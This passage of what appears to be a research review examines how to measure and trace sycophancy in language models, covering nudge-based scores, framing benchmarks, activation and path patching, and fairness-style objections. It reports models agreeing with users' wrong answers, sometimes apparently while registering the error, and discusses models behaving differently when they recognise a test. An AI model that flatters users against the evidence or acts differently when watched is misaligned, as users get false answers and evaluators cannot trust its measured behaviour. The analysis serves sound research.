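$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{A} \mid \text{nudge toward A}) + \tau}{P(\text{A} \mid \text{nudge away from A}) + \tau},$$

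where each $P$ is the share of prompts on which the model chooses A, and $\tau$ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the nudge makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chooses A ten times as often when nudged toward it. The method needs no correct answers and no second model as a judge.

They tested six models on 500 prompts of each of three kinds: moral judgments of people who describe a quarrel online, choices between two written responses, and contested yes-or-no questions. These are the average scores they report for the extremes:

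| Task | Most sycophantic | Least sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | Mistral Large 3: 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.13 |
| Choice between responses | Mistral Large 3: 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.25 |
| Contested questions | Gemma 3 4B: 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5: −0.06 |

Scores generally rose as the nudge went from "maybe" to "probably" to "certainly", although Claude Haiku moved against confident users on the contested questions. The grammatical form of the nudge also had a large effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two responses, "Consider that it's certainly A" and its opposite gave a score of 1.83, while "Isn't it certainly A?" and its opposite gave 0.02, possibly because "Consider that" sounds like an instruction. Both pairs express the same opinion with the same certainty, so treatment variation irrelevance fails here.

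Some of the largest scores reflect the formula more than the model. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition. With 500 prompts, that is possible only if the model never chose A after the opposite nudge, because a single A would have kept the score below 2.7. The score also depends on which answer we call A. If a model chooses A on 95% of prompts when nudged toward it and on 85% when nudged away, $S$ is 0.05. If we score the other answer instead, the same behavior gives rates of 15% when nudged toward it and 5% when nudged away, and $S$ is 0.48.

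A more basic objection is that Bhalla and Gligorić count any response to a user's stated confidence as yielding to social pressure, even though that confidence can be evidence.

A model that gave each user's opinion its proper weight would still count as sycophantic, and more so with confident users. Suppose its log-odds for A, before any nudge, are spread evenly between −2 and 2 across the prompts. If hesitant users are right 62% of the time, a nudge should move the log-odds by 0.5 in the direction of the user's opinion. The model then chooses A on 62.5% of prompts after a nudge toward A and on 37.5% after a nudge away from A, which gives a score of 0.22. If confident users are right 80% of the time, the nudge should move the log-odds by 1.4, and the score is 0.74.

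The objection is weaker for the questions that Bhalla and Gligorić chose, which have no agreed answers that a user's confidence could indicate. But a person's firm preference between two responses is probably still some evidence of which one other people would prefer. An experimenter could control for this by stating in the prompt that this user is equally accurate whether certain or hesitant. If the score still rose with stated certainty, the value of that certainty as evidence could not explain the increase.

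Bhalla and Gligorić also had models work through what they would answer under the opposite nudge before giving a final answer. On contested questions with confident nudges, this reduced Claude Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Sonnet still responded to explicit evidence for or against a claim, so the procedure had not made it ignore everything the prompt added. But that result doesn't show whether the model still gives any weight to the word of a reliable user.

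### Eight framings of one situation

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, compare more kinds of framing. They presented each situation to nine open models in eight ways: neutrally, with confidence, with hesitation, with a request for reassurance, with the agreement of other people, with distress, with other people's doubts, and with an instruction to judge independently. The situations came from three sets: requests for advice, quarrels in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and statements that rest on unsupported assumptions. Each reply counts as sycophantic (1) or not (0). The sensitivity score for a situation is the share of the 28 possible pairs of framings on which these labels differ:

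$$SPSS_i = \frac{1}{28} \sum_{a < b} |Syc_{i,a} - Syc_{i,b}|.$$

If one framing gives a different label from the other seven, the score is 0.25. The maximum is 0.57, when four framings give one label and four give the other. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.23 on the statements with unsupported assumptions. On requests for advice, Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.12, but it was sycophantic in 67% of cases under the neutral framing. A low score can therefore mean that a model affirms the user regardless of framing.

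Huang and colleagues also tried the second remedy on a subset of the situations, replacing three of the framings with two paraphrases each. The figures are changes relative to the neutral prompt, in percentage points:

| Framing | Unsupported statements: original → paraphrases | Quarrels: original → paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Request for reassurance | +22.4 → +19.8 | +15.3 → +14.2 |
| Distress | −0.8 → +1.4 | +5.2 → +6.1 |
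| Instruction to judge independently | −19.6 → −18.2 | −4.2 → −2.9 |

The effect of asking for reassurance persists across rewordings, so we can reasonably treat it as one effect, at least for these wordings. The effect of distress on the unsupported statements changes sign, but both figures are close to zero.

The framings test different things. A request for reassurance shows what the user wants but gives almost no evidence about who is right. "Other people around me also think this statement is true" reports several opinions, which may be evidence. Huang and colleagues argue that a model's judgment should stay stable when the underlying facts do. That is reasonable for the request for reassurance but doubtful for the report that others agree. The sensitivity score combines the changes in judgment under all the framings, and it also rises when a model follows an instruction to judge independently.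 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores the direction of each change and recommend reading it alongside the signed effects of each framing.

### The choice of reference prompt

An effect is a difference between two prompts, so the reference prompt is half of its definition. Suppose the model answers B in 56.5% of runs when the user says "I think it's B". We can compare this with three other prompts, using the earlier figures and an invented 5% for a user who suggests A:

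| Reference prompt | Share answering B | Effect of "I think it's B" | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 13.5% | 43 points | Evidence, pressure and the presence of an extra sentence |
| The user suggests A | 5% | 51.5 points | Evidence and pressure from two opposite opinions |
| A third party says it's B | 30.5% | 26 points | Pressure, plus any difference in reliability between the user and the third party |

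All three are correct answers to different questions. The first measures how much the remark changed the answer, which is the effect that the requirements on causal paths refer to. But the two prompts differ in length and in whether they mention B, so this comparison needs a control for the extra sentence.

Prompts that state opposite opinions can differ by a single letter, which makes the edit much cleaner. But we can't tell which of the two opinions moved the answer. A model that follows users only when they suggest B can get the same result as one that follows them half as strongly whichever answer they suggest. The comparison can also miss an effect. Suppose any remark makes the model treat the question as a trick and raises the share of B answers from 13.5% to 30%, whichever lake the user favours. The difference between the opposite prompts is then zero, and so is the score in *SWAY*,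 although the remark changed many answers.

The third comparison, which BASIL uses, comes closest to measuring the wish to please, but only if the user and the third party are well matched.

Prompts with no opinion may be hard to find in ordinary conversation. One statement in *SyPS* begins, "Because I know he does not care about what I have to say". The neutral framing presents it without further comment, but the sentence already contains the user's view. Adding "I am completely sure this statement is true" therefore shows the effect of expressing more confidence, not of introducing an opinion.

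### Rewrites that change too much

An experimenter who wrote the prompt can easily delete the one sentence that states an opinion. In real messages, the opinion often runs through the whole text, and researchers usually ask another language model to rewrite it. The rewrite may also correct the spelling, shorten the message or make it more polite. Style edits can change much of the text. In the MedPerturb experiments, the median edit to add hedges changed the equivalent of 57% of a description's tokens, and the median edit to add expressive language changed 53%. Making one 58-token question more expressive required 222 token changes.

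RATE, a method for studying reward models (the models that score replies during training), deals with imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice. To apply it here, we would remove the user's opinion in the first rewrite, then put it back into the rewritten text in the second. We would then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so that both texts contain the side effects of rewriting.

Suppose a message containing the opinion gives log-odds of 0.5 for B. The opinion raises the log-odds by 2, and any rewriting raises them by 0.5 because the model treats polished messages as more credible. The first rewrite, which removes the opinion, has log-odds of $0.5 - 2 + 0.5 = -1$. Comparing it with the original gives an effect of 1.5, which is too small. The second rewrite, which restores the opinion, has log-odds of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 2.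 This works only if the side effects are the same in both rewrites. If the second rewrite restores "I think it's B" as "I firmly believe it's B", the comparison will include the effect of the added confidence.

### Prompts that look like tests

An edit can also make a prompt recognizable as part of an experiment. *SWAY* uses the nudge "Consider that OP is maybe an asshole, will you?", and few users end a question that way. Researchers have also published many tests in which a short wrong opinion follows a multiple-choice question, so that format is familiar too. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, that detection becomes part of the intervention.

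Suppose a model answers B in 13.5% of runs without the remark. With the remark, it answers B in 56.5% of runs if it doesn't recognise a test, but it ignores the remark if it does. If the remark reveals the test half the time, the model answers B in 35% of runs with the remark. The measured effect is then 21.5 points, half of what real users would encounter, and more runs would not correct the error.

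The problem remains even if the model recognises both prompts as tests equally often, because the comparison then measures how it behaves in tests. The surgical trials had a similar limitation, since a hospital whose surgeons had not taken part could expect different results.

To make experimental prompts harder to recognize as tests, the experimenter can start from real messages and change as little as possible. Another precaution is to ask people, or the model itself in a separate conversation, to pick out the experimental prompts from a mix that includes real ones. If they can't, recognition is less likely to explain the result. If they can, the experimenter should at least check whether the effect is smaller for the prompts they find easiest to identify. The model's written reasoning may also mention that a prompt looks like a test, but the model may recognize a test without mentioning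 it.

### What a report should state

A claim about the effect of a user's opinion means something definite if the report of the experiment gives the following:

1. **The exact prompts.** These include the position of the remark, any instructions that precede the conversation, and the sampling settings.
2. **The wordings and their weights.** The report should give the result for each wording separately and say how often each one counts towards the average. With a single wording, the claim is about that sentence only.
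3. **The evidence in each wording.** If the prompt doesn't state how reliable the user is, the report should state what reliability it assumes and how large a shift that would justify.
4. **The reference prompt.** A figure relative to no opinion should not appear next to one relative to the opposite opinion as if they measured the same thing.
5. **The effect of a harmless edit of the same size.** The comparison should be paired by question and should record the direction of each change as well as its size.
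6. **What else changed.** If a model rewrote the prompts, the report should describe how the researchers checked for changes in length, tone and confidence.
7. **Whether the prompts pass for real ones.** If nobody checked, the result describes the model's behaviour on test prompts.

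## Tracing paths inside the model

Changing a prompt shows how a model responds to different words, but not which parts of the network produce the response. Researchers with access to the network's internals can intervene partway through its computation. In principle, they could change the model's belief without changing its tendency to please, or the reverse.

Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a long list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block that processes each token separately. The heads and blocks add their results to the token's list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The network predicts the next token from the last token's residual stream.

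### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of the network's state in one run with the state from a run on another prompt. It applies the two-run procedure described earlier for obtaining $Y(1, M(0))$ to a single component $M$, such as an attention head. The researcher saves the component's output from a run without the remark, substitutes it in a run with the remark, and recomputes all later layers. The change in the answer measures the total indirect effect through $M$. Copying the output in the other direction, from the run with the remark to the run without it, produces $Y(0, M(1))$ and measures the pure indirect effect. With the earlier invented figures for belief, the first patch lowers the share of B answers by 11 percentage points and the second raises it by 17.

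The two directions can disagree much more than this. Suppose the remark reaches the answer through two heads, and either is enough to make the model answer B. If we restore either head alone to its state without the remark, the other still produces B, so neither seems to matter. If we copy either head's state from the run with the remark into the run without it, the model answers B, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines such interactions and points out that information can also bypass any component through the residual stream.

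### Path patching

Patching a head affects everything that depends on it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains that this captures the head's total effect on the output, and that isolating a direct effect means changing only the value that passes along one connection. Path patching does this. To test the connection from a head $h$ to a later head $g$:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
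2. Run the prompt with the remark again, with $h$ in its state without the remark and all other heads frozen in their state with it. Record the input that $g$ receives.
3. Run the prompt with the remark once more, give $g$ the recorded input, and let everything after $g$ respond.

Freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching $g$ through them. The result is a path-specific effect for the paths that use this connection, measured from the prompt with the remark.

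Researchers also use two cruder interventions. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average, and steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. Neither uses the value the component would have had under another prompt, so they measure something different:

| Procedure | Answer produced | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|
| Copy $M$ into the run with the remark | $Y(1, M(0))$ | Total indirect effect |
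| Copy $M$ into the run without the remark | $Y(0, M(1))$ | Pure indirect effect |
| Copy along one connection and freeze the rest | A nested counterfactual for that connection | Path-specific effect |
| Ablate or steer $M$ in the run with the remark | $Y(1, m)$ | Effect of the component on the answer |

Ablating a component can change the answer even if the remark never affects that component. To measure the remark's controlled direct effect, a researcher has to ablate the component under both prompts and compare the answers.

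All of these are usually averages over many questions, so opposite effects can cancel. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) raises this problem for a well-known early study, which identified 26 attention heads that the small model GPT-2 uses to find the indirect object of a sentence.

### Where the opinion enters

*When Truth Is Overridden* used patching both to reduce sycophancy and to induce it. The experiments first used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an intermediate state to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's wrong answer led in the early layers. By about layer 19, the model favoured the wrong answer if the user had stated it and the correct answer if the user had given no opinion. Copying the layer 32 state from the run without the opinion into the run with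 it reduced sycophancy by 36%. The reverse patch made the model agree with the wrong answer in 47% of cases.

Layer 32 is this model's last, and nearly all paths have merged by then. A patch there would change the answer whether the opinion had acted through belief, sycophancy or simple repetition. It would confirm that the late state produces the answer but wouldn't distinguish the paths.

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a user's opinion first affects the model's answer. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly alone but wrongly after the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". To distinguish how the model processes an opinion from how it ordinarily chooses an answer, they made a third prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the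 letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model's answer changes from D to B in this case too, but because B is now correct.

They measured how much of the original answer each patch restored. Let $\Delta$ be the log-odds of the original answer against the new one. The score is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}.$$

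If $\Delta$ is 3 for the plain prompt, $-1$ after the opinion and 2 after the patch, the score is $3/4$. The score is the total indirect effect divided by the total effect.

When only the letters had changed, patching the last token's residual stream had almost no effect before layer 17. When the user had given an opinion, the same patch began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer. A few early heads carried it there. Copying the states of the top four heads from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% (the researchers had kept only such cases) to 13.5%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

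When the user described the answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four were the same. Some of the other heads involved in that case encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently suppressed it.

The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice instead of the answer's content. When Chen and colleagues copied these heads' output into a run on an unrelated question, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied the output of the later retrieval heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports a similar split between pointer and content. The heads that determine the answer copy whichever option they attend to, and persuasion mostly changes where they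 attend. The paper showed this by restoring only the attention pattern and leaving the content available for copying unchanged.

According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), researchers do not sufficiently understand how post-training (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) produces sycophancy inside a model. Chen and colleagues have a partial answer. Seven of the assistant's ten main opinion heads were already among the top ten in the raw version of Llama, but the assistant's ten had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the raw version. The retrieval heads barely changed. The prompts in this comparison included the statement "The answer is (B)" without attributing it to anyone, so post-training may have increased the weight of assertions in general, not only of users' opinions.

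The experiments covered only wrong opinions on questions the model could answer. They did not test whether patching the four heads would also stop the model from accepting a correction when the user was right. If it did, the patch would be closer to total invariance than to honesty.

### A signal that the user is wrong

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) measured how much each attention head's output differed between prompts in which the user's opinion was wrong and prompts in which it was right, with the opinion followed by "Am I correct?". Pandey also compared each head's output on false and true statements with no user involved. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 heads with the largest differences were the same in both comparisons. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the median overlap was 67%.

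Setting the shared heads' output to zero in Gemma raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in judging isolated statements, which went from 69% to 70%. Path patching on 275 connections showed nearly identical patterns for the two tasks (correlation 0.993). Pandey concludes that when these models are sycophantic, they register the error but still agree with the user.

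The results for Gemma don't quite establish this. Silencing the heads made the model agree more, so the heads help it disagree. Without the intervention, the model resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, so an average over all prompts could mostly reflect those cases. The signal might be weak or absent in the cases where the model gave in.

Qwen3 8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the evaluation set. Its heads still distinguished wrong opinions from right ones, and 25 of the top 34 were shared with the true-or-false task. But silencing them reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the result in Gemma. The same kind of head seems to support resistance in one model and agreement in another, so it is hard to assign these heads a single function.

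Silencing these heads did not change Gemma's accuracy at judging statements, so the model must also represent errors elsewhere. The heads may connect that information to contradicting the user.

In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, which chance could explain. Copying in the heads' states from another prompt did have an effect. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy, in which other components can make up for the loss of the heads. The example of the two sufficient heads has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

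*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) also found that models represent agreeing with a false claim differently from agreeing with a true one. For each behavior, the researchers averaged a model's activations over examples with the behavior, did the same for examples without it, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

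Steering along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 17 points across layers, and changed the other behaviors by at most about 1 point. Suppressing false agreement may therefore leave flattery unchanged. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' weight deletions, which did not reduce praise for users' work.

The separation of the two kinds of agreement is weaker evidence that a sycophantic model represents a claim as false while agreeing with it. Before steering, the model almost never agreed with a false claim in these tests, so the examples used to find the direction can't have been typical of its behavior. The direction may partly represent the difference between reading false and true sentences.

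### A contract for licensed and forbidden influence

*When Truth Is Overridden* varied the user's claimed expertise, but claiming to be a beginner or a professor doesn't determine how much weight the user's opinion should carry as evidence. Yang and Yeung stated the user's reliability in the prompt, so they could test the requirement that a model's report change with genuine evidence but not with pressure, phrasing or prestige.

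In their "Bayesian-witness" benchmark, described earlier, the model infers a hidden state from several signals. The two states start out equally likely, so the correct log-odds are the sum of the signals' log-likelihood ratios. If one signal favours B by 4 to 1 and another favours A by 2 to 1, the odds of B are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The model reports an answer, a confidence level and whether a caveat is needed.

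As described earlier, pressure changed 77% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and restyling the prompt changed none. The restyling result rules out the explanation that any change to the prompt alters the model's answers.

Yang and Yeung then looked for the part of the network that holds the report. At layer 24 of 28, they replaced the state that precedes the answer with one from a case with the opposite answer. The model switched to the opposite answer 95% of the time, compared with 3% when the replacement came from a case with the same answer. Sixteen of the thousands of directions in the state accounted for most of this effect.

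Their intervention, the "clamp", uses two runs:

1. Write a reference prompt that removes the pressure and keeps the evidence.
2. Run the model on the reference prompt and save its state in layers 24 to 27.
3. Run it on the original prompt and replace the state in those layers with the saved one.

They scored how often the model resisted pressure and how often it updated on evidence:

| Method | Resist | Update |
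|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Steering in one fixed direction | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Clamp on 16 directions | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Clamp on the whole state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained module with no reference run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Steering applies the same push regardless of where the influence comes from, so it reduced the model's updating on evidence as well as its yielding. The clamp avoided this because the reference run already included the model's response to the evidence.

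If $x$ is the original prompt, $x^*$ the reference and $R$ the clamped state, the model's output is the nested counterfactual $Y(x, R(x^*))$. If no influence bypasses $R$, this equals $Y(x^*)$, the answer to the reference prompt. At the end of the network, the clamp covers almost everything that determines the answer, so the perfect score is close to what we would get by discarding the original prompt and answering the reference. Whoever writes $x^*$ separates the evidence from the pressure by doing so. In the causal graph, the reference blocks the forbidden arrow where it leaves the user's message, as the prompts with separate components did.

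Yang and Yeung describe the two-run result as an upper bound that depends on being able to construct a reference, not as a deployed solution. The last row of the table is closer to what a chatbot would need, because the module has to work from the original prompt alone. They tested this setup on only 50 cases, and the 95% confidence interval for resistance runs from 0.60 to 0.84. They don't take the gap as proof that the original run lacks the necessary information, because a better module might recover it.

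The clamp on 16 directions is more informative about the network, because the rest of the state still comes from the original prompt. Yang and Yeung tested it on ordinary multiple-choice questions in three models from different companies. Under insistent pushback, the models changed their answers 58% to 90% of the time. With directions learned on half the questions, the clamp kept the model's answer on the other half in 79% to 95% of cases. With a reference from a different question, it did so in only 33% to 38% of cases, so the clamp carries the content of a particular answer and doesn't just make the model resist pushback.

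Yang and Yeung also gave models a reliable correction to a wrong answer while the user pushed a different wrong option. The whole-state clamp raised the share of answers that followed the correction from 62% to 84% in Qwen, from 57% to 68% in Mistral and from 73% to 87% in Llama. Yang and Yeung tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

They describe the fault as one of reporting, in which the underlying belief survives the pressure. Their evidence is that the model answers well without pressure, but this concerns only $M(0)$, the belief it holds in that condition. It doesn't establish that $M(1)$, the belief held under pressure, is also intact. A state four layers from the end of the network is too close to the answer to establish this either.

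### Written reasoning as a mediator

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a researcher can read and edit part of the mediator without knowing anything about the network's internal states. *Sycophantic Anchors* used this to find the sentence at which a model starts to agree with the user.

The experiments covered four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each conversation had several turns in which the user described a personal stake or some uncertainty, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. The models could answer these questions correctly more than half the time in a neutral setting. To test the $k$th sentence of a piece of reasoning, the researchers had the model finish the reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. The sentence's importance is the loss of accuracy:

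$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \text{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}) - \text{acc}(s_1, \dots, s_k).$$

If the model reaches the correct answer in 16 of 20 continuations that start before a sentence and 4 of 20 that start after it, that sentence's importance score is 0.6. The researchers call any sentence that scores at least 0.5 a sycophantic anchor. With 20 continuations on each side, chance typically moves the score by up to about 0.16, so few anchors should be due to chance.

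In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic traces contained a strong anchor, usually in the first 5% to 15% of the text. Only 13% of the correct traces contained a sentence that raised accuracy as much. The paper infers that sycophantic reasoning depends on single pivotal sentences, while correct reasoning is spread over many steps. Some of that difference may be arithmetic, because a model that starts out reaching the correct answer 80% of the time can lose 80 points of accuracy at one sentence but gain only 20.

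About 41% of the anchors contained plausible but incorrect reasons, and 22% presented the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer. In the Llama-based model, a classifier that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt could barely predict these turns (55%, where guessing gives 50%), but it reached 73% at the anchor. The paper concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. In the smallest model, however, the classifier reached 68% at the end of the prompt, so some of the tendency may be present before the reasoning starts.

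Importance measures how a sentence affects the answer when the user's suggestion is already in the prompt, not how much of the suggestion's effect passes through that sentence. To measure that, a researcher could take reasoning the model wrote without the suggestion, place it after the prompt that contains the suggestion, and let the model answer. The answer is $Y(1, M(0))$, where $M$ is the written reasoning. If the model still agreed with the user, the suggestion would be affecting the answer through a route that the written reasoning doesn't show.

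### Does the model know better?

The studies offer mixed evidence on whether a sycophantic model recognizes the user's error and agrees anyway, which would be dishonest, or adopts the user's belief.

Pandey's results favour the first account, as does a hypothesis in *Sycophantic Anchors* that sycophantic sentences are easier to detect because the model is suppressing an answer it knows. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* found that Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer once the user had given an opinion. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the late heads simply retrieved the user's option. Shapira and colleagues found that sycophancy and deference to reliable sources share weights, which also suggests that models update too readily.

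However, the logit lens can't rule out a suppressed belief. Chen and colleagues point out that it detects an answer only once the network has put that answer into a form ready for output.

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Pandey's users ask "Am I correct?", which requires the model to compare a claim with its stored information. Chen and colleagues ask it to pick an option, and an opinion in the prompt can direct it to the wrong one before it makes any comparison. "Are you sure?" seems to work differently, since the model has already given the correct answer and some heads encode it. I think both accounts are probably right about some prompts, and that the evidence so far doesn't support a claim as general as "the model knows better".

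### From a component to a label

Each of these interpretations gives a component a name such as "belief", "opinion" or "deference". Patching shows that changing the component changes the answer, but there are several problems with concluding from this that the name is accurate.

A patched run combines states that no prompt would produce together, such as a head's output from a conversation without an opinion and everything else from one with it. The network was not trained on such combinations, so a changed answer may partly reflect the disruption itself. Controls help with this problem. Yang and Yeung, for example, also patched from a case with the same answer, which disturbed the network too but rarely changed the answer.

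Removing a component is even less informative. When Yang and Yeung deleted the state that holds the report from layers 24 to 27, accuracy fell to 53%, about chance. But deleting a random set of directions of the same size and similar variability also reduced it to 53%. They therefore base their claim on a different comparison, in which the part of the patch in the report's directions produced a resistance score of 0.90 and an equally large change in other directions produced 0.38.

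A label found in one model may also be wrong for another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in to a false claim with adopting a user's opinion on a question that has no correct answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for these two behaviors were similar (a cosine of 0.84), and a classifier trained on either worked well on the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were nearly unrelated ($-0.11$), and the classifiers transferred poorly.

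Even a correctly located component may lie on both paths. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads are a likely recanting witness, because they carry the user's choice, which both paths depend on. Path patching could send different values along the two paths, but only after someone identified which later components form the belief.

To help with this, a researcher could keep the user's remark in the prompt, ask how much cable a survey ship should load for each lake, and repeat the patch. Patching a component that carries belief should change both the recommended amount of cable and the stated answer, while patching one that only shifts the answer to please the user should change only the stated answer. Patching the opinion heads would probably change both, which would show that the remark had affected the model's belief, but not whether it had acted as evidence or as pressure.

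## Objections to counterfactual fairness, applied to honesty

Critics of counterfactual fairness object to the definition itself, so even a complete map of the paths inside a network would not answer them. Some deny that we can change a person's race or sex and hold everything else fixed. Others object that the choice of permitted paths is a moral judgement, that counterfactually fair rules can leave everyone worse off, or that the causal definition amounts to a simpler statistical one. The honesty requirements have the same form as the fairness definitions, so they may have the same faults.

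### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

Path-specific effects depend on modularity, the assumption that we can intervene on one variable in a causal model without also intervening on another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that social categories violate this assumption. In their example, a causal diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. But these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it. A modular model would imply that if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism and its other effects would stay the same.

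They say the same about sex and choice of department at Berkeley. Drawing an arrow from sex to department choice assumes that sex would be the same trait whatever subjects a society considered male. On their view, the link between men and mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. A natural direct effect of sex, with choice of department held fixed, would then have no clear meaning.

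Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejected measuring discrimination by changing the race of an otherwise identical person. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what race would have to be for such a change to make sense. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a position in a hierarchy with a particular history, we can't change it for one person without changing the rest of the world. Perhaps the only remaining option is to treat race as a biological trait, a view they consider scientifically outdated.

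Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument in three premises:

1. Direct racial discrimination occurs only if a person's race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is a social construction, so its effects are not modular.

It follows that causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

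One reply is that experiments on discrimination don't need to change anyone's race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, in which Royals wear purple capes and Non-Royals step off the sidewalk to let them pass. Giving a Non-Royal a cape would be a good test of whether people on the sidewalk treat the two groups differently, though it would not explain why the society privileges Royals. Researchers who send employers identical résumés under different names likewise change a signal of race.

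Mossé and colleagues instead accept that race consists partly of things like names and schooling, but put race and its constituents in separate causal models. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at red objects. "Red" and "crimson" can't be separate causes in one model, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. But one model can describe the bird's behaviour using red and blue, and another using crimson, scarlet and cyan. The coarser model is accurate if every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on pecking. Whether race works like this is largely an empirical question. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé may affect callbacks differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university.

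The objection has little force against an experiment that adds the remark "I think it's B" to a question about lakes. The remark is not essential to the question, and an experimenter can delete it without changing any other word. The remark can be worded in multiple ways, which remains a problem, but a practical one.

The objection is stronger when the variable is the user's identity. Yang and Yeung want a model's reports to respond to evidence but not to prestige. A physician's training and experience make their opinion good evidence and also give the title its prestige. An experimenter can write "I'm a physician, but I'm right no more often than chance", just as one can describe a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that such a case isolates the effect of the category, because the title still gets its meaning from what physicians are generally like.

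The title also changes what the rest of the message means. "I've seen this drug cause that rash" is an anecdote from most people and clinical experience from a physician. Suppose the title alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a claim, and the sentence adds 0.2 when a layperson writes it and 1.5 when a physician does. The title then adds 1.8 in a message with the sentence, compared with 0.5 in a message without it. Mossé and colleagues cite evidence that a name suggesting an applicant's race similarly changes how people interpret the university and work experience on a résumé.

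Religious belief and distress are even harder to remove from a message. Someone who asks whether to delay a baby's baptism until the godparents can travel has told the model something about their faith, even without saying "I'm Catholic". A distressed user may never mention distress but ask the same question four times in slightly different words, and removing every sign of that distress would change the message itself.

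Fairness researchers sometimes avoid the problem by studying perceived race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this is the predominant approach in causal inference. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it because we can't say what a perception of race is until we say what race is. Weinberger also thinks a person's actual race matters. He accepts the potentially controversial consequence that an employer who rejects a white applicant because they mistakenly believe the applicant is Black has not racially discriminated against that person.

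For honesty, the model's perception is the right thing to study, because a model can only weigh the evidence it has. If a layperson convincingly claims to be a physician, a model that gives the claim its proper weight is honest even though the claim is false.

The requirement that evidence have its proper weight also avoids much of the constitutive objection, because it depends only on how strongly the whole message, taken as evidence, favours B over A. We don't need to know what the same user would have written as a layperson, or to separate a physician's expertise from their prestige. We can therefore say that a model gave a physician's message too much weight, but the objection still prevents us from saying precisely how much of the excess weight was due to the physician's title.

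### Who chooses the permitted paths

Experiments on social categories also require a decision about what to hold fixed. Mossé and colleagues cite a US Supreme Court case about a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but only the dissenters' holds sexual orientation fixed.

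Kohler-Hausmann argues that no causal test can settle disputes about discrimination, because "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, meaning that it both describes an action and evaluates it. To apply it, we need an account of what constitutes the social category at issue and a moral theory of what is fair.

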